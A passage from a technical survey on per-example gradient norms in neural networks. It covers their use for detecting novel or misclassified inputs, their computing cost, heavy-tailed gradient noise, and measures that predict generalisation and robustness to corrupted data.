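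Feature size could still distinguish the errors if the network responds more weakly or more strongly to inputs it gets wrong. In the ImageNet network that Huang and colleagues studied, familiar images had larger features and more confident outputs than novel ones. With a uniform target, the gap between the output and the target is also larger for familiar images, and multiplying it by the feature size separates the two groups better than either factor does alone. With the predicted label as the target, the gap is smaller for familiar images while the feature size is still larger, so the two factors offset each other in the product.

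For example, suppose a familiar input has 94% confidence and a feature size of 10, while a novel one has 90% confidence and a feature size of 5. With the predicted label, their L1 norms are 1.2 and 1.0, so the novel input looks slightly more familiar. With a uniform target, three classes and the remaining probability split evenly, the norms are 12.1 and 5.7. The uniform target therefore helps with confident outputs on novel inputs. It may help less with a misclassified photograph of an ordinary cat, because its features can be of normal size.

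### Two opposed intuitions about novel inputs

Lee and AlRegib (2020), in *Gradients as a Measure of Uncertainty in Neural Networks*, compute gradients using a label unlike any the network was trained on, and expect them to be large for novel inputs. In their example, a classifier trained only on dogs and horses is given the label "car". If the input is a dog, the network already has suitable features and only needs to connect them to the new label. The network must also learn new features when the input is unfamiliar, so the update should be larger.

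*Probing the Purview of Neural Networks via Gradient Analysis* (Lee, Lehman and colleagues, 2023) extends this idea with the concept of "purview", the additional capacity a network would need to represent an input properly. A network trained on simple data has learned few features, so novel inputs should require larger changes. Consistent with this, the paper's plots show the largest gap between familiar and novel data for a network trained on MNIST, and smaller gaps for networks trained on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. However, the plots show averages for each class, which can be well separated even when the norms of individual images overlap.

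Huang and colleagues instead expect familiar images to produce larger gradients than novel ones. A network should be confident about a familiar image, so its output is far from the uniform target and the gradient is large. Its output for a novel image should already be flatter, which makes the gradient smaller. When they replaced the uniform target with the predicted label, novel images had the larger gradient norms, though the norms for novel and familiar images overlapped a great deal. A large gradient therefore does not in itself indicate a novel input.

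Igoe and colleagues describe both groups as using a uniform target, but Lee and AlRegib assign a label of 1 to every class and use binary cross-entropy, which treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question. With softmax cross-entropy, an all-ones label would give C times the gradient of a uniform target, where C is the number of classes. Binary cross-entropy normally converts each score to a probability separately, so its gradient depends on how high the scores are as well as on the differences between them.

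Subtracting 5 from each of the photograph's scores of 1.95, 0.69 and 0 leaves the softmax output at 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. But with the all-ones label, it raises the L1 output term for binary cross-entropy from 0.32 to 0.98. The two groups measure different quantities, so both results can be right. Lee and AlRegib also pass the squared norms from all layers to a small detector trained on familiar and unfamiliar examples. The detector can learn whether larger or smaller norms indicate an unfamiliar example.

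Igoe and colleagues doubt the explanation that novel images require the network to learn new features. To fit one image to an artificial label, a network only has to change its output for that image, which does not require features that work on other images. They tested a loss that added one training image from each class, so that the update would have to preserve the existing classification. Last-layer gradients detected novel images with an average AUROC of 0.925, compared with 0.787 for gradients from all layers. If feature learning explained the signal, gradients from all layers should have performed better.

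The difference in the overall averages came from the network trained on CIFAR-10, where the all-layer score was at chance. On the other four combinations of datasets, the two versions averaged about 0.93 each. The experiment does not support the feature-learning explanation, but it is weaker evidence against that explanation than the overall averages suggest.

### What earlier layers could add

The norm of the last-layer gradient depends only on the output probabilities and the feature size. Gradients from earlier layers also depend on the activations inside the network and on how strongly each layer affects the output, so in principle they could distinguish two inputs with the same output and feature size.

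It does not remove the problem with confident errors. Katharopoulos and Fleuret (2018), in *Not All Samples Are Created Equal*, show that the gradient norm of any layer is at most

size of the layer's input × amplification between that layer and the output × output error

The output error, the gradient of the loss with respect to the scores, is p − t here. They argue that common normalisation methods make activations similar in size across inputs, so the output error accounts for most of the variation in the norm. For a confident error in the three-class example, the length of p − t is 0.024 with the predicted label and 1.39 with the true one. The other two factors would have to be about 57 times larger than usual to compensate. A uniform target avoids this shrinkage, but it still works only if the activations behind wrong answers differ from those behind right ones.

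There is also a statistical reason to use the whole network. Grünefeld, Frellsen and Hardmeier (2026), in *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms*, ask how much a prediction would vary across different settings of the weights that are consistent with the training data. If g is the gradient of the predicted probability and Σ describes how the plausible weights vary together, a straight-line approximation gives

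variance of the prediction ≈ gᵀΣg

Σ is far too large to estimate well for a big network, so the method replaces it with a multiple of the identity matrix, which treats all weights as independent and equally uncertain. The variance is then proportional to the squared gradient norm. On six small classification problems, where much slower sampling methods could estimate the variance directly, the rank correlation between those estimates and the squared gradient norm ranged from 0.44 to 0.99.

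The gradient of a probability p has p times the norm of the gradient of the loss, −ln p. With the predicted label, the L1 output term therefore becomes 2p(1 − p), which is 0.04 and 0.48 for the two outputs in the example. It also approaches zero as confidence approaches 100%. A novel input does not always produce a large variance, as Grünefeld and colleagues explain. A linear classifier cannot be very uncertain about an input far from its decision boundary, even if the input is unlike anything in the training data.

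So far, using more layers has not clearly helped to detect novel images. Huang and colleagues got better results from the last layer than from all parameters, and Igoe and colleagues found mostly small differences in either direction.

### Computing cost

The last-layer norm needs no backward pass. A network with 2,048 features and 1,000 classes has about two million slopes in its final layer, but the factorisation gives their norm from 3,048 numbers that the network has already computed to make its prediction. The extra computation in production would therefore be negligible. *Online Importance Sampling for Stochastic Gradient Optimization* (2023) similarly computes the output error from the network's output and uses it as a quick substitute for the full norm when choosing training examples.

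Full-network gradient norms require a backward pass, which Katharopoulos and Fleuret assume takes twice as long as a forward pass. Adding one for every input would roughly triple the computation. A statistic computed over a window of inputs can use a sample of them, and running the backward pass on 5% of inputs would add about 10% to the computation. But a score used to decide whether to hold back each answer has to be computed for every input.

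The number of backward passes also depends on the target. The predicted label and the uniform distribution each need one. Averaging the gradient norm over all possible labels generally needs one per class, or 1,000 for an ImageNet classifier. Lee and AlRegib introduced their artificial label partly to avoid this. For last-layer gradients, the average has a closed formula, so a separate pass for each class is unnecessary.

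Standard software returns the gradient summed over a batch, and the individual norms can't be recovered from that sum. Processing inputs one at a time gives the individual norms but uses hardware inefficiently. *Efficient Per-Example Gradient Computations* (Goodfellow, 2015) applies the outer-product factorisation to every fully connected layer. For each input, a layer's squared gradient norm is the squared length of its incoming activations times the squared length of the error signal at its output. Backpropagation already produces both vectors for the whole batch. In layers 1,000 units wide, computing the norms adds on the order of a thousandth of the work of the backward pass.

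The shortcut fails when a layer uses the same weights several times for one input, as a transformer does for each token in a text. The gradient is then a sum of outer products, which can partly cancel. *Normalization Layer Per-Example Gradients are Sufficient to Predict Gradient Noise Scale* (2024) describes an extension that needs two tables of products, each covering every pair of positions in the sequence, so its memory use grows with the square of the sequence length. Beyond about 700 tokens, the two tables hold more numbers than the gradient of a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, and computing that gradient directly may be more efficient.

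Storing complete gradients for every input is rarely practical. For a model with a billion parameters and a batch of 32, they would take 128 gigabytes at four bytes per number. *Large Language Models Can Be Strong Differentially Private Learners* (2021) describes how to avoid this storage for networks that do not share weights between layers. The software computes each layer's gradient norms, one per input, and discards that layer's gradients before moving to the next. The full norm for each input is the square root of the sum of its squared layer norms. The backward pass still needs activations that ordinary prediction software discards.

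These computing requirements are modest compared with some alternatives. Grünefeld and colleagues timed their full-network method against techniques that have a language model generate several extra answers and check whether they agree. Excluding the time to generate the original answer, the gradient method was 46 to 107 times faster on one H100 graphics processor.

### Access to the weights

An organisation that runs its own model can compute any of these norms, and so can a company that sells access to a closed model. The company's customers usually cannot, because backpropagation requires the weights and internal activations, and even the last-layer norm requires the features.

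A customer who receives probabilities can still compute the output term. With the L1 norm and the predicted label as the target, the largest probability is enough. If the target is uniform instead, the customer needs the number of classes, C, and every probability above 1/C, because the total excess above 1/C equals the total shortfall below it. Without the feature size, however, the output term is just another measure of confidence. A customer who receives only a label or text cannot compute the output term.

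Customers who train their own final layer on features from a closed model can compute the last-layer gradient norm, but not the gradients of the supplier's layers. The supplier could also calculate a norm and return it with each answer without releasing the weights. The customer would need to know which target and layers the supplier used, because the same value could be reassuring or worrying depending on the target.

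Running the inputs through an open model instead is a poor substitute. Its gradients depend on its own weights, and the relationship between norms and errors may not transfer. Grünefeld and colleagues trained a classifier to predict correct answers from the uncertainty estimates of three language models, then applied it to a fourth. The classifier performed at chance or worse, even after they adjusted for the size of each model's parameters. In some cases the relationship between the gradient norm and correctness was reversed.

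## Gradient distributions during training and generalisation

If the tail ratio ranked models by generalisation, an operator could compare the ratios of two trained networks and deploy the one likely to do better on unseen data. The only evidence on the ratio itself is the small MNIST table, where better networks had higher ratios. Researchers have studied other gradient statistics for longer. Since 2019, they have tested whether they can predict how well a network generalises from the tails of gradient noise, the agreement between per-sample gradients, or the size of the last-layer gradient.

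### Heavy-tailed noise and wide minima

Training normally computes each update from a small random batch of examples. Gradient noise is the difference between the batch's gradient and the gradient over the whole training set. Many theorists assumed that this noise is normally distributed, because a batch gradient is an average, and averages of many independent values tend towards a normal distribution.

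That tendency requires the individual values to have finite variance. Şimşekli, Sagun and Gürbüzbalaban (2019), in *A Tail-Index Analysis of Stochastic Gradient Noise in Deep Neural Networks*, considered the case where the variance is infinite. Suitably scaled sums then tend towards an α-stable distribution, whose tail index α lies between 0 and 2. The distribution is normal when α = 2. When α is below 2, the variance is infinite, and a smaller α means a heavier tail.

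The index can be estimated from how fast sums grow. The sum of 100 independent normal values is typically 10 times the size of a single value, but with α = 1 it is typically 100 times the size. In general, sums of K values grow as K^(1/α), which gives

1/α ≈ (average of ln |sum of K values| − average of ln |single value|) ÷ ln K

Şimşekli and colleagues applied this estimator to fully connected networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and to AlexNet trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. α was far below 2 in every configuration. It was between 1.1 and 1.2 for the fully connected networks on CIFAR-10, and between 1.0 and 1.1 for versions of AlexNet wide enough to perform reasonably well.

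The argument connecting these tails to generalisation concerns the shape of the loss. Training settles in a minimum, a point at the bottom of a basin where small changes to the weights do not reduce the loss. Many researchers have long believed that networks in wide basins do better on unseen data than networks in narrow ones.

If the noise is normally distributed, the weights must climb out of a basin gradually, and the escape time grows as exp(2H/ε²) for a basin of depth H and noise of size ε. If the noise is heavy-tailed with tail index α, a single large jump can carry the weights out, and the escape time grows only as 1/ε^α, whatever the depth. For example, if 2H/ε² is 10, halving ε makes escape about ten trillion times slower with normal noise, but only twice as slow with heavy-tailed noise of index 1.

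For a single weight and two basins, where width is the distance from the minimum to the ridge between them, the theory gives

time in the wide basin ÷ time in the narrow basin = (wide width ÷ narrow width)^α

So heavy-tailed noise favours wide basins, however deep the narrow ones are. By this formula, the preference weakens as the tail gets heavier (smaller α). If one basin is four times as wide as the other, the weight spends 14 times as long in the wider one when α is 1.9, but only 4.6 times as long when α is 1.1. Şimşekli and colleagues say the opposite, that a smaller α makes a jump into a wide basin more likely.

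### The tail index and test error

The original measurements already fitted poorly with the idea that heavier tails mark better networks. The narrowest networks in the AlexNet experiments, with 2 to 8 filters per layer on CIFAR-10, had the heaviest tails and performed badly. As the networks widened and improved, α rose, meaning the tails became lighter. On MNIST, by contrast, larger fully connected networks had heavier tails.

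Şimşekli, Gürbüzbalaban and colleagues (2019) tested the link to generalisation directly in *On the Heavy-Tailed Theory of Stochastic Gradient Descent for Deep Neural Networks*, a longer version of the first paper. They trained a network with three hidden layers on MNIST, using 20 combinations of step size and batch size. Larger steps and smaller batches make training noisier, which up to a point improves accuracy on unseen data.

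Test error improved with noise as expected, but α stayed in a narrow band near 1. Its small movements correlated positively with test error under one loss function and negatively under another. Şimşekli and colleagues concluded that they could not attribute the improvement to a lower α, though they took the correlations as a hint of an underlying connection. Even if a connection exists, an operator could not use α to rank models without first finding the sign of the correlation for each loss function.

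The longer paper also corrected a histogram in the first paper. The original histogram pooled gradient noise from the whole of training, and its heavy tail was meant to show how far the noise is from normal. But pooling samples from normal distributions with different spreads can produce a heavy tail even when none of the distributions has one. In the corrected version, the noise looked close to normal after the first update and heavy-tailed only after the last.

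### Tails across weights and tails across batches

Combining the coordinates of a gradient into one list can produce the same effect. Suppose the noise in every weight is exactly normal, with a standard deviation of 1 for 99% of the weights and 100 for the rest. About one value in 315 in the combined list is then larger than 100 in magnitude, which is about ten times the list's standard deviation. A normal distribution with that standard deviation would practically never produce such a value.

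Şimşekli and colleagues had pooled the coordinates of all the noise vectors before estimating α. In *On the Overlooked Structure of Stochastic Gradients*, Xie, Tang and colleagues (2022) separated variation across weights from variation across batches. (A different Xie led the group that estimates accuracy from gradients.) They froze a network's weights, drew 5,000 random batches and arranged the gradients in a table with one row per weight and one column per batch. Each column holds one batch's gradient across all the weights, and each row holds one weight's gradient across all the batches, so the variation within a row is caused by random sampling.

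They then ran formal tests on each column and row. The table gives the share that passed for LeNet, a small image classifier, with batches of 100.

| Dataset | Network | Columns consistent with a power law | Rows consistent with a power law | Rows consistent with a normal distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Untrained | 76.6% | 0.08% | 65.1% |
| MNIST | Trained | 60.6% | 0.05% | 62.0% |
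| CIFAR-10 | Untrained | 81.8% | 0% | 66.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | Trained | 69.2% | 0% | 56.6% |

The power-law tails appeared across weights but almost never across batches. Xie, Tang and colleagues therefore argue that the earlier work measured how unequal the gradients are across weights and mistook this for a property of batch sampling.

The paper's evidence against power-law noise is stronger than its evidence for normal noise. At the 5% significance level, about 95% of truly normal rows should pass the test for normality, but only 57% to 67% of the rows tested did. The rate stayed well below 95% even with batches of 1,000. With small batches, few rows passed either test, so the noise probably has some other distribution.

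The tail ratio compares the gradient norms of individual inputs, so it describes neither the rows nor the columns. As in the camera example, averaging over batches hides most of the tail in those norms.

### Heavy-tailed weights

Some studies linking heavy tails to generalisation measure the trained weights instead of the gradients. Weights can become heavy-tailed even when the data are not. Consider a model with one weight w that predicts y as w times x. With squared loss and learning rate η, one training step on a single example changes the weight to

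(1 − ηx²) × w + ηxy

Suppose x is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and η is 0.5. In about 5% of steps, the absolute value of x is greater than 2, and the step multiplies w by a number whose absolute value is greater than 1. Several such steps in a row can make w very large, so the distribution of w across many training runs has a heavy tail.

Raj, Barsbey and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic Stability of Heavy-Tailed Stochastic Gradient Descent on Least Squares*, summarise earlier theory showing that, for squared loss and normal data, these tails become heavier with larger learning rates or smaller batches. Earlier bounds on generalisation error also implied that heavier tails are always better, but in experiments the relationship was only partly monotonic.

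Raj and colleagues explain the discrepancy for least-squares models using algorithmic stability. An algorithm is stable if replacing one training example barely changes the trained model's loss on any input. The expected generalisation gap cannot exceed the largest such change. They model training as a continuous process with α-stable noise and prove that, for data with suitable variance, stability improves as α falls from 2 to some threshold above 1. The guarantee does not apply below that threshold. They also prove matching lower bounds, so the dependence on α is not an artefact of loose upper bounds.

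The one-weight case suggests why the same noise can help or hurt depending on the variance of the data. The trained weight typically deviates from the ordinary least-squares solution by about (αs)^(−1/α), where s is the average squared input. With s = 10, lowering α from 2 to 1.2 reduces the deviation from 0.22 to 0.13, but with s = 0.3, the same change increases it from 1.3 to 2.3.

When α is below 2, the expected squared loss is infinite, so these results require a different loss. Raj and colleagues measure stability with the absolute error raised to a power smaller than α. The theory describes how training noise affects the weights. The weights are fixed in deployment, so a statistic computed from them alone does not change when the inputs do.

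### Agreement between per-sample gradients

Per-sample measures are closer to the tail ratio, although several of the most successful ones depend on the direction of the gradients, which the ratio ignores. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Why Neural Networks Generalize Well Through GSNR of Parameters*, define a gradient signal-to-noise ratio for each weight:

r = (mean of the weight's slope over inputs)² ÷ variance of the slope over inputs

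A high value means that most inputs push the weight in the same direction. Such a weight is more likely to reflect a pattern that also occurs in unseen data.

The derivation rests on a simple observation. The average gradient over n training examples contains a signal shared with unseen data and sampling noise that is not shared. A training step follows both, but only the signal reduces the loss on new examples. If R is the expected fall in test loss divided by the expected fall in training loss for one small step, then

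R = 1 − (1/n) × Σ W_j ÷ (r_j + 1/n)

where W_j is the share of the fall in training loss that comes from updating weight j. If every weight has the same ratio r, this simplifies to nr/(nr + 1). With 1,000 training examples, an r of 0.01 gives R = 0.91, so the step helps on unseen data almost as much as on the training data. An r of 0.0001 gives R = 0.09, and the step mostly fits noise.

The formula assumes a small learning rate and a network that has not yet overfitted. Liu and colleagues tested it with a small convolutional network on MNIST, varying the number of training examples, the number of channels and the share of random labels. Early in training, the measured and predicted values of R nearly matched. After 2,500 passes through the data, the two were more scattered but still highly correlated. Experiments on CIFAR-10 gave similar results.

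Networks reached zero training loss with either real or random labels, but the average gradient signal-to-noise ratio rose with real labels and stayed low throughout training with random ones. The ratio therefore distinguished the network that had learned from the one that had memorised, which training loss could not do.

A tail ratio might not reflect this distinction. Suppose 1,000 inputs all have gradients of length 1. The tail ratio is 1 whether all the gradients point the same way or half of them point opposite to the rest, but the signal-to-noise ratio is infinite in the first case and zero in the second.

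### Gradient-Weight Alignment

A more recent measure combines direction with a penalty for heavy tails. Hölzl, Rueckert and Kaissis (2025), in *Gradient-Weight Alignment as a Train-Time Proxy for Generalization in Classification Tasks*, take the negative last-layer gradient of each training example, which is the direction in which that example would move the weights. An example's alignment is the cosine of the angle between this direction and the weights themselves. It is 1 if the example would simply make the existing weights larger and −1 if it would shrink them. The summary over all examples is

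Gradient-Weight Alignment = mean alignment ÷ (excess kurtosis of the alignments + 1.2)

Excess kurtosis is 0 for a normal distribution and positive for one with heavier tails. With a mean alignment of 0.1, normally distributed alignments score 0.083, while alignments with a Laplace distribution, which has an excess kurtosis of 3, score 0.024.

Hölzl and colleagues used the score to decide when to stop training, keeping the network from the point where the score peaked. They compared this with the usual method of holding back some labelled data and stopping when accuracy on that data peaks. On CIFAR-10 with different amounts of label noise, their method gave an average test accuracy 0.4 percentage points higher than the usual method did with 10% of the data held back.

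The score needs no held-out set, so the networks selected with it trained on all the data, which may account for part of the gain. When only 1% of the data was held out, the usual method of selecting by held-out accuracy did slightly better on ImageNet's standard validation images, with 73.46% accuracy against 73.28% for a vision transformer and 71.60% against 71.25% for a convolutional network. The new score took less time to compute, adding about 2.5 seconds to each pass through ImageNet, compared with 16 seconds for checking accuracy on the held-out 1%.

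Hölzl and colleagues drop the kurtosis term when comparing networks and use only the highest mean alignment each reached during training, which correlates strongly with test accuracy across two architectures. Much of the variation in accuracy came from training on different amounts of label noise. The results therefore support mean alignment as a sign of how coherent the training data are, but they do not test whether a heavy tail marks a worse model.

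The same score behaves differently when training starts from a pretrained network. It begins high and dips before rising again. Hölzl and colleagues changed their stopping rule to wait for the dip, because the initial high value could otherwise look like the peak.

### The size of the classifier-head gradient

Wu and Summa (2026), in *Model-Centric Diagnostics*, use a simpler statistic. They take a labelled batch, average its last-layer gradients and compute the length of the result. In the notation of the previous section, this is

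head-gradient norm = length of the average of (p − t) × h over the batch

They expect better features to let the final layer converge, leaving a smaller gradient. Across 25 ImageNet classifiers, they report a correlation of −0.845 between the norm of this gradient and accuracy. Among five ResNets of different depths, the correlation was −0.965 and the rank correlation −0.9, so ordering the models from smallest to largest norm ranks them from most to least accurate, with one neighbouring pair swapped.

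Wu and Summa describe these results as illustrative and leave rigorous tests to a later paper. They present the figure for 25 models as a comparison across architectures, but their method section describes correlations over each network's training, so it is not entirely clear what the figure measures. They also warn that ranking models from different families "remains unreliable".

A more basic concern is that the norm uses true labels. When a network assigns a high probability to the correct class, p − t is small, and so is the head gradient. A labelled head-gradient norm can therefore predict accuracy because it contains much of the same information. One image-segmentation test used the same sample of 500 labelled images to compute both the gradients and the accuracy of each of 12 models. The rank correlation was −0.979, but someone with those labels could have measured accuracy directly.

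Choosing the best point in a single training run was harder. With the same settings for seven architectures, the selected networks were on average 4.24 percentage points less accurate than the best available ones. Tuning the settings separately for each architecture reduced the gap to 1.12 points, a result Wu and Summa call an optimistic upper bound on performance. Whether larger or smaller gradients are better also depends on the task. For a network that generates images by removing noise, larger gradients were associated with better images.

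On MNIST, the typical gradient also shrank as networks improved, which raised the tail ratio. So a small head-gradient norm and a high tail ratio can both be signs of an accurate network.

### Borrowing measures of income inequality

*Predicting Deep Neural Network Generalization with Perturbation Response Curves*, by Schiff, Quanz and colleagues, is the nearest precedent for judging a network by an inequality statistic. It adapts two measures of income inequality, the Gini coefficient and the Palma ratio, to networks' accuracy on altered training data, not to their gradients.

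They blended pairs of training images in varying proportions, plotted accuracy against the strength of the blend, and took a running total of the area under this curve from left to right. They did the same for an ideal network, whose accuracy stays at 100%. The Gi-score is the area between the two running-total curves divided by the area under the ideal one, so 0 is best.

For example, suppose two networks both fall to 50% accuracy at the strongest blend, so a test at that strength alone would show no difference between them. One declines steadily from 100%, while the other drops to 50% almost immediately and stays there. Their Gi-scores are about 0.17 and 0.5, respectively.

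Schiff and colleagues tested the scores on 550 networks from a 2020 competition on predicting generalisation. All the networks fitted their training data almost perfectly, so the task was to predict how far accuracy would fall on unseen data. The competition measured how much information a score gives about this drop beyond what the training settings provide.

The best single Gi-score averaged 21.41 on this measure, almost the same as the competition winner's 21.43. Its results on individual tasks ranged from 0.84 for one architecture on CIFAR-10 to 42.44 on photographs of flowers. Combining it with accuracy at a single blend strength raised the average to 23.62.

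The Pal-score divides the area under the running total for the strongest 60% of blends by the area for the weakest 10%. It did worse on average than the Gi-score in all four versions that Schiff and colleagues compared.

The Gi-score depends on the overall level of accuracy, whereas the Pal-score, like the tail ratio, stays the same when every value is halved. A network with 50% accuracy at every blend strength has a Gi-score of 0.5 because the comparison is with perfect accuracy. An ordinary Gini coefficient would be 0 because the accuracy is spread equally. The Gi-score's advantage may have other causes, but the result gives no reason to think that discarding the overall level helps.

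Both scores measure inequality across perturbation strengths after averaging accuracy over inputs, so they do not show whether unequal gradients across inputs predict generalisation. However, they show that summarising a whole curve can add information to a measurement at one point, which is another reason to record several quantiles of the gradient norms.

### Which examples fill the tail

A large gradient on a training example can mean that the network has failed to learn something it should know, or that the example is unusual or mislabelled. In *Estimating Example Difficulty using Variance of Gradients*, Agarwal, D’souza and Hooker studied which images have the most variable gradients during training.

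The Variance of Gradients score measures how much an image's input gradients vary during training. These gradients, which describe how the network's output for one class changes with each pixel, are computed for versions of the network saved at different points in training. The score is the standard deviation of each pixel's gradient across those versions, averaged over pixels and adjusted for differences between classes.

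Images with low scores tended to show a centred object on a plain background, while high-scoring images showed cluttered scenes, extreme close-ups, unusual angles and partly hidden or blurred objects. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, the network made more errors late in training on test images with high scores. The pattern held when Agarwal and colleagues replaced the true label with the predicted one.

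When Agarwal and colleagues shuffled 20% of the training labels, the network still memorised the whole training set, but the shuffled examples had a significantly different distribution of scores, with higher scores for images that required memorisation. Hölzl and colleagues found a similar pattern with a different measure in the noisy version of CIFAR-10, where nearly all the examples they displayed with gradients opposing the weights had wrong labels.

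This makes the tail ratio hard to interpret as a property of the model. In the three-class example, confident errors on 2% of inputs gave a ratio of 25. If the network were right about every image and an annotator mislabelled 2% of them, the ratio would be the same.

Hard examples can also affect a network's tail ratio. A dataset of posed product photographs will contain fewer unusual images than one gathered from street cameras, so the same network can have different ratios on the two. To compare models fairly, an engineer would have to compute their ratios on the same inputs with the same labels.

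The timing of the measurement matters too. Images with high Variance of Gradients scores had lower error rates than other images in the first three passes through the data, but higher error rates in the last three. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that easy images dominate the early updates and difficult ones dominate later. Two networks at different stages of training could therefore have similar gradient tails made up of different images.

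### Large comparisons and fragile measures

A measure can correlate with accuracy across a few networks because both depend on the same training setting. In *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019) tried to rule this out when comparing over 40 measures. They trained more than 10,000 convolutional networks, systematically varying settings such as width, depth and learning rate.

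Many measures based on the size of the weights predicted generalisation poorly, and some correlated with it in the wrong direction. Measures of sharpness, meaning how much the loss rises when the weights change slightly, did best overall. Gradient noise was also promising, but it was measured as a variance, so the result gives no evidence about the ratio of a percentile to the mean.

Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues (2020) re-examined this approach in *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* and objected that an average over many comparisons can hide consistent failures. For example, a measure might rank networks correctly when they differ in depth but wrongly whenever they differ in width. When they looked at the worst cases instead of the average, every measure they studied failed under some conditions.

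Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, instead test whether measures stay the same under small changes to training that barely affect a network's performance, and find that many do not. These changes include adjusting the learning rate or switching between variants of gradient descent. They can even reverse the trend in the path norm, a widely used measure of the size of a network's weights, as the amount of training data grows.

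Besides staying stable when performance is unaffected, a useful measure has to change when performance does. One measure that Zhang and Louis examined, from a family of theoretical bounds known as PAC-Bayes, is less sensitive to training settings than many others, but it fails to reflect differences in the complexity of the data, which also affect generalisation.

Zhang and Louis recommend that anyone who proposes a measure check it for fragility. Nobody appears to have published such a check for the tail ratio, but a simple calculation suggests it would do badly. The three-class network that is confidently wrong about 2% of images has a ratio of 25. Doubling every weight in its final layer doubles all the class scores, which leaves their order, and therefore every prediction, unchanged. The network becomes more confident, and the gradients on the images it gets right shrink almost to zero.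 The tail ratio rises to 49, although accuracy has not changed.

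## Gradient statistics and accuracy on corrupted or shifted data

The comparisons so far mostly tested networks on unseen data from the same source as their training data. Deployed networks also have to process images affected by fog, noise or unfamiliar cameras. An engineer could use a gradient statistic before deployment to predict which of several trained networks will be most accurate on such images, and an operator could use it after deployment to estimate how accurate the chosen network still is.

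### Choosing a network before the data change

Nakai, Fadhloun and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift*, trained almost 13,000 classifiers on CIFAR-10 and tested whether 40 measures could identify those least affected by altered images. They used three architectures: a three-layer convolutional network, a 32-layer ResNet and Network in Network, an older convolutional design. For each architecture, they varied settings such as the optimiser, learning rate, batch size and weight decay (a penalty on large weights). The altered images came from CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-10-P, in the second of which each image becomes a sequence of slightly perturbed frames. All 40 measures use only the original training data and, where necessary, its labels.

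The study scores each measure in three ways:

- Kendall's rank correlation is the share of pairs of networks that the measure and the accuracy gap put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. Nakai and colleagues computed it among networks that differ in a single setting, then averaged.
- The sign error is the share of such comparisons that the measure gets wrong, with more weight on pairs whose gaps clearly differ. A value of 0.5 is chance.
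- Regret shows what happens when an engineer picks the network with the best value of the measure. It is 0 if that network has the smallest gap in its group and 1 if it has the largest.

The gap is usually training accuracy minus accuracy on altered images. If the gaps in a group range from 20 to 60 percentage points, a regret of 0.135 corresponds to a gap of 25.4 points.

The table gives the average regret for the main gradient measures and some simpler choices, with 95% intervals in brackets. The first column of results covers 26 groups of networks that fit their training data almost perfectly. The second covers 28 groups with no such requirement.

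| Basis for choosing | Near-perfect fit only | All networks |
|---|---|---|
| Input-gradient norm | 0.135 (0.088–0.189) | 0.144 (0.060–0.253) |
| Variance of the parameter gradient across batches | 0.160 (0.111–0.216) | 0.274 (0.182–0.368) |
| Parameter-gradient norm | 0.183 (0.115–0.261) | 0.281 (0.186–0.385) |
| Gradient noise scale | 0.465 (0.356–0.571) | 0.223 (0.129–0.331) |
| Cross-entropy on training data | 0.195 (0.122–0.275) | 0.292 (0.196–0.395) |
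| Accuracy on clean validation images | 0.178 (0.111–0.255) | 0.300 (0.210–0.398) |
| Random choice | 0.394 (0.360–0.426) | 0.478 (0.424–0.530) |

The input-gradient norm ranked second of the 40 measures in the first column, just behind a sharpness measure with a regret of 0.132. It clearly beat random choice, but its advantage over clean validation accuracy is much less certain because the intervals overlap. The intervals also don't account for the trained networks that the groups share, so they understate the uncertainty.

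Input gradients should help here because they measure how sensitive the loss is to small changes in the pixels. Adding random noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel changes the loss by an amount whose standard deviation is roughly σ times the input-gradient norm. The perturbation sequences in the main experiments consist of this kind of noise, at one severity. The argument is weaker for fog or blur, which change many pixels together and by larger amounts. It does not apply directly to parameter gradients, and in both columns the parameter-gradient norm did about as well as the training loss.

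### What the filter changes

The near-perfect networks are those with a training cross-entropy of at most 0.01. Nakai and colleagues did not specify this threshold in advance. It removes about a quarter of the networks and restricts the range of cross-entropy, which is one of the measures under test.

The threshold has the useful side effect of making a network's gap almost the same as its error rate on altered images. A misclassified image has a cross-entropy of at least 0.69, because its true class has a probability of at most one half, so a network that passes the filter misclassifies at most 1.4% of its training images. Without the filter, a network with 60% accuracy on training images and 50% on altered ones has a gap of only 10 points, which looks excellent despite the low accuracy. This probably explains why choosing by validation accuracy works so much worse in the second column.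 Nakai and colleagues caution that minimising the gap is not the same as maximising accuracy. The two are nearly equivalent in the filtered groups, so those results matter more to an engineer who wants an accurate network.

This affects how to interpret the gradient noise scale, the only one of the five gradient measures that, like the tail ratio, doesn't depend on the overall size of the gradients. For each weight, it divides the variance of the gradient across batches by the square of the mean gradient, then averages over the weights. It is essentially the inverse of the signal-to-noise ratio that Liu and colleagues studied, computed over batches instead of single inputs. It did much better among all networks than among the filtered ones, where it did no better than random choice.

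One possible explanation is that a partly trained network still has a large average gradient, and so a low noise scale. It also tends to have a small gap, because its training accuracy is low. A low noise scale may therefore indicate unfinished training more than robustness. The tail ratio compares inputs instead of batches and could behave differently, but the good results for the input-gradient norm may not extend to a scale-free gradient statistic.

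The ranking of measures also changes with the architecture and the strength of the corruption. On the ResNets, the five gradient measures together picked a network from the best fifth of its group only 13% of the time, compared with 20% for random choice, but this result is based on only six groups. The input-gradient norm had a regret of 0.13 at the mildest severity of CIFAR-10-C, 0.32 at the next and 0.12 at the highest. These differences may be due to chance, since each of these severities had only four or five groups, but they still give an engineer little reason to trust the measure at any one severity.

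### Failures along the learning rate

The appendix results for the parameter-gradient norm show where the norm fails as a reliability signal. The gap between training and corrupted accuracy is the drop from training images to clean test images plus the drop from clean test images to corrupted ones. The table gives the norm's rank correlation with each on CIFAR-10-C. A positive value means that networks with larger gradients had larger drops.

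| Architecture | Setting that differs | Training to clean | Clean to corrupted | Training to corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-layer network | Learning rate | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| Three-layer network | Weight decay | −0.19 | 0.07 | 0.04 |
| ResNet | Learning rate | 0.53 | −0.54 | 0.18 |
| ResNet | Weight decay | −0.34 | 0.32 | 0.24 |
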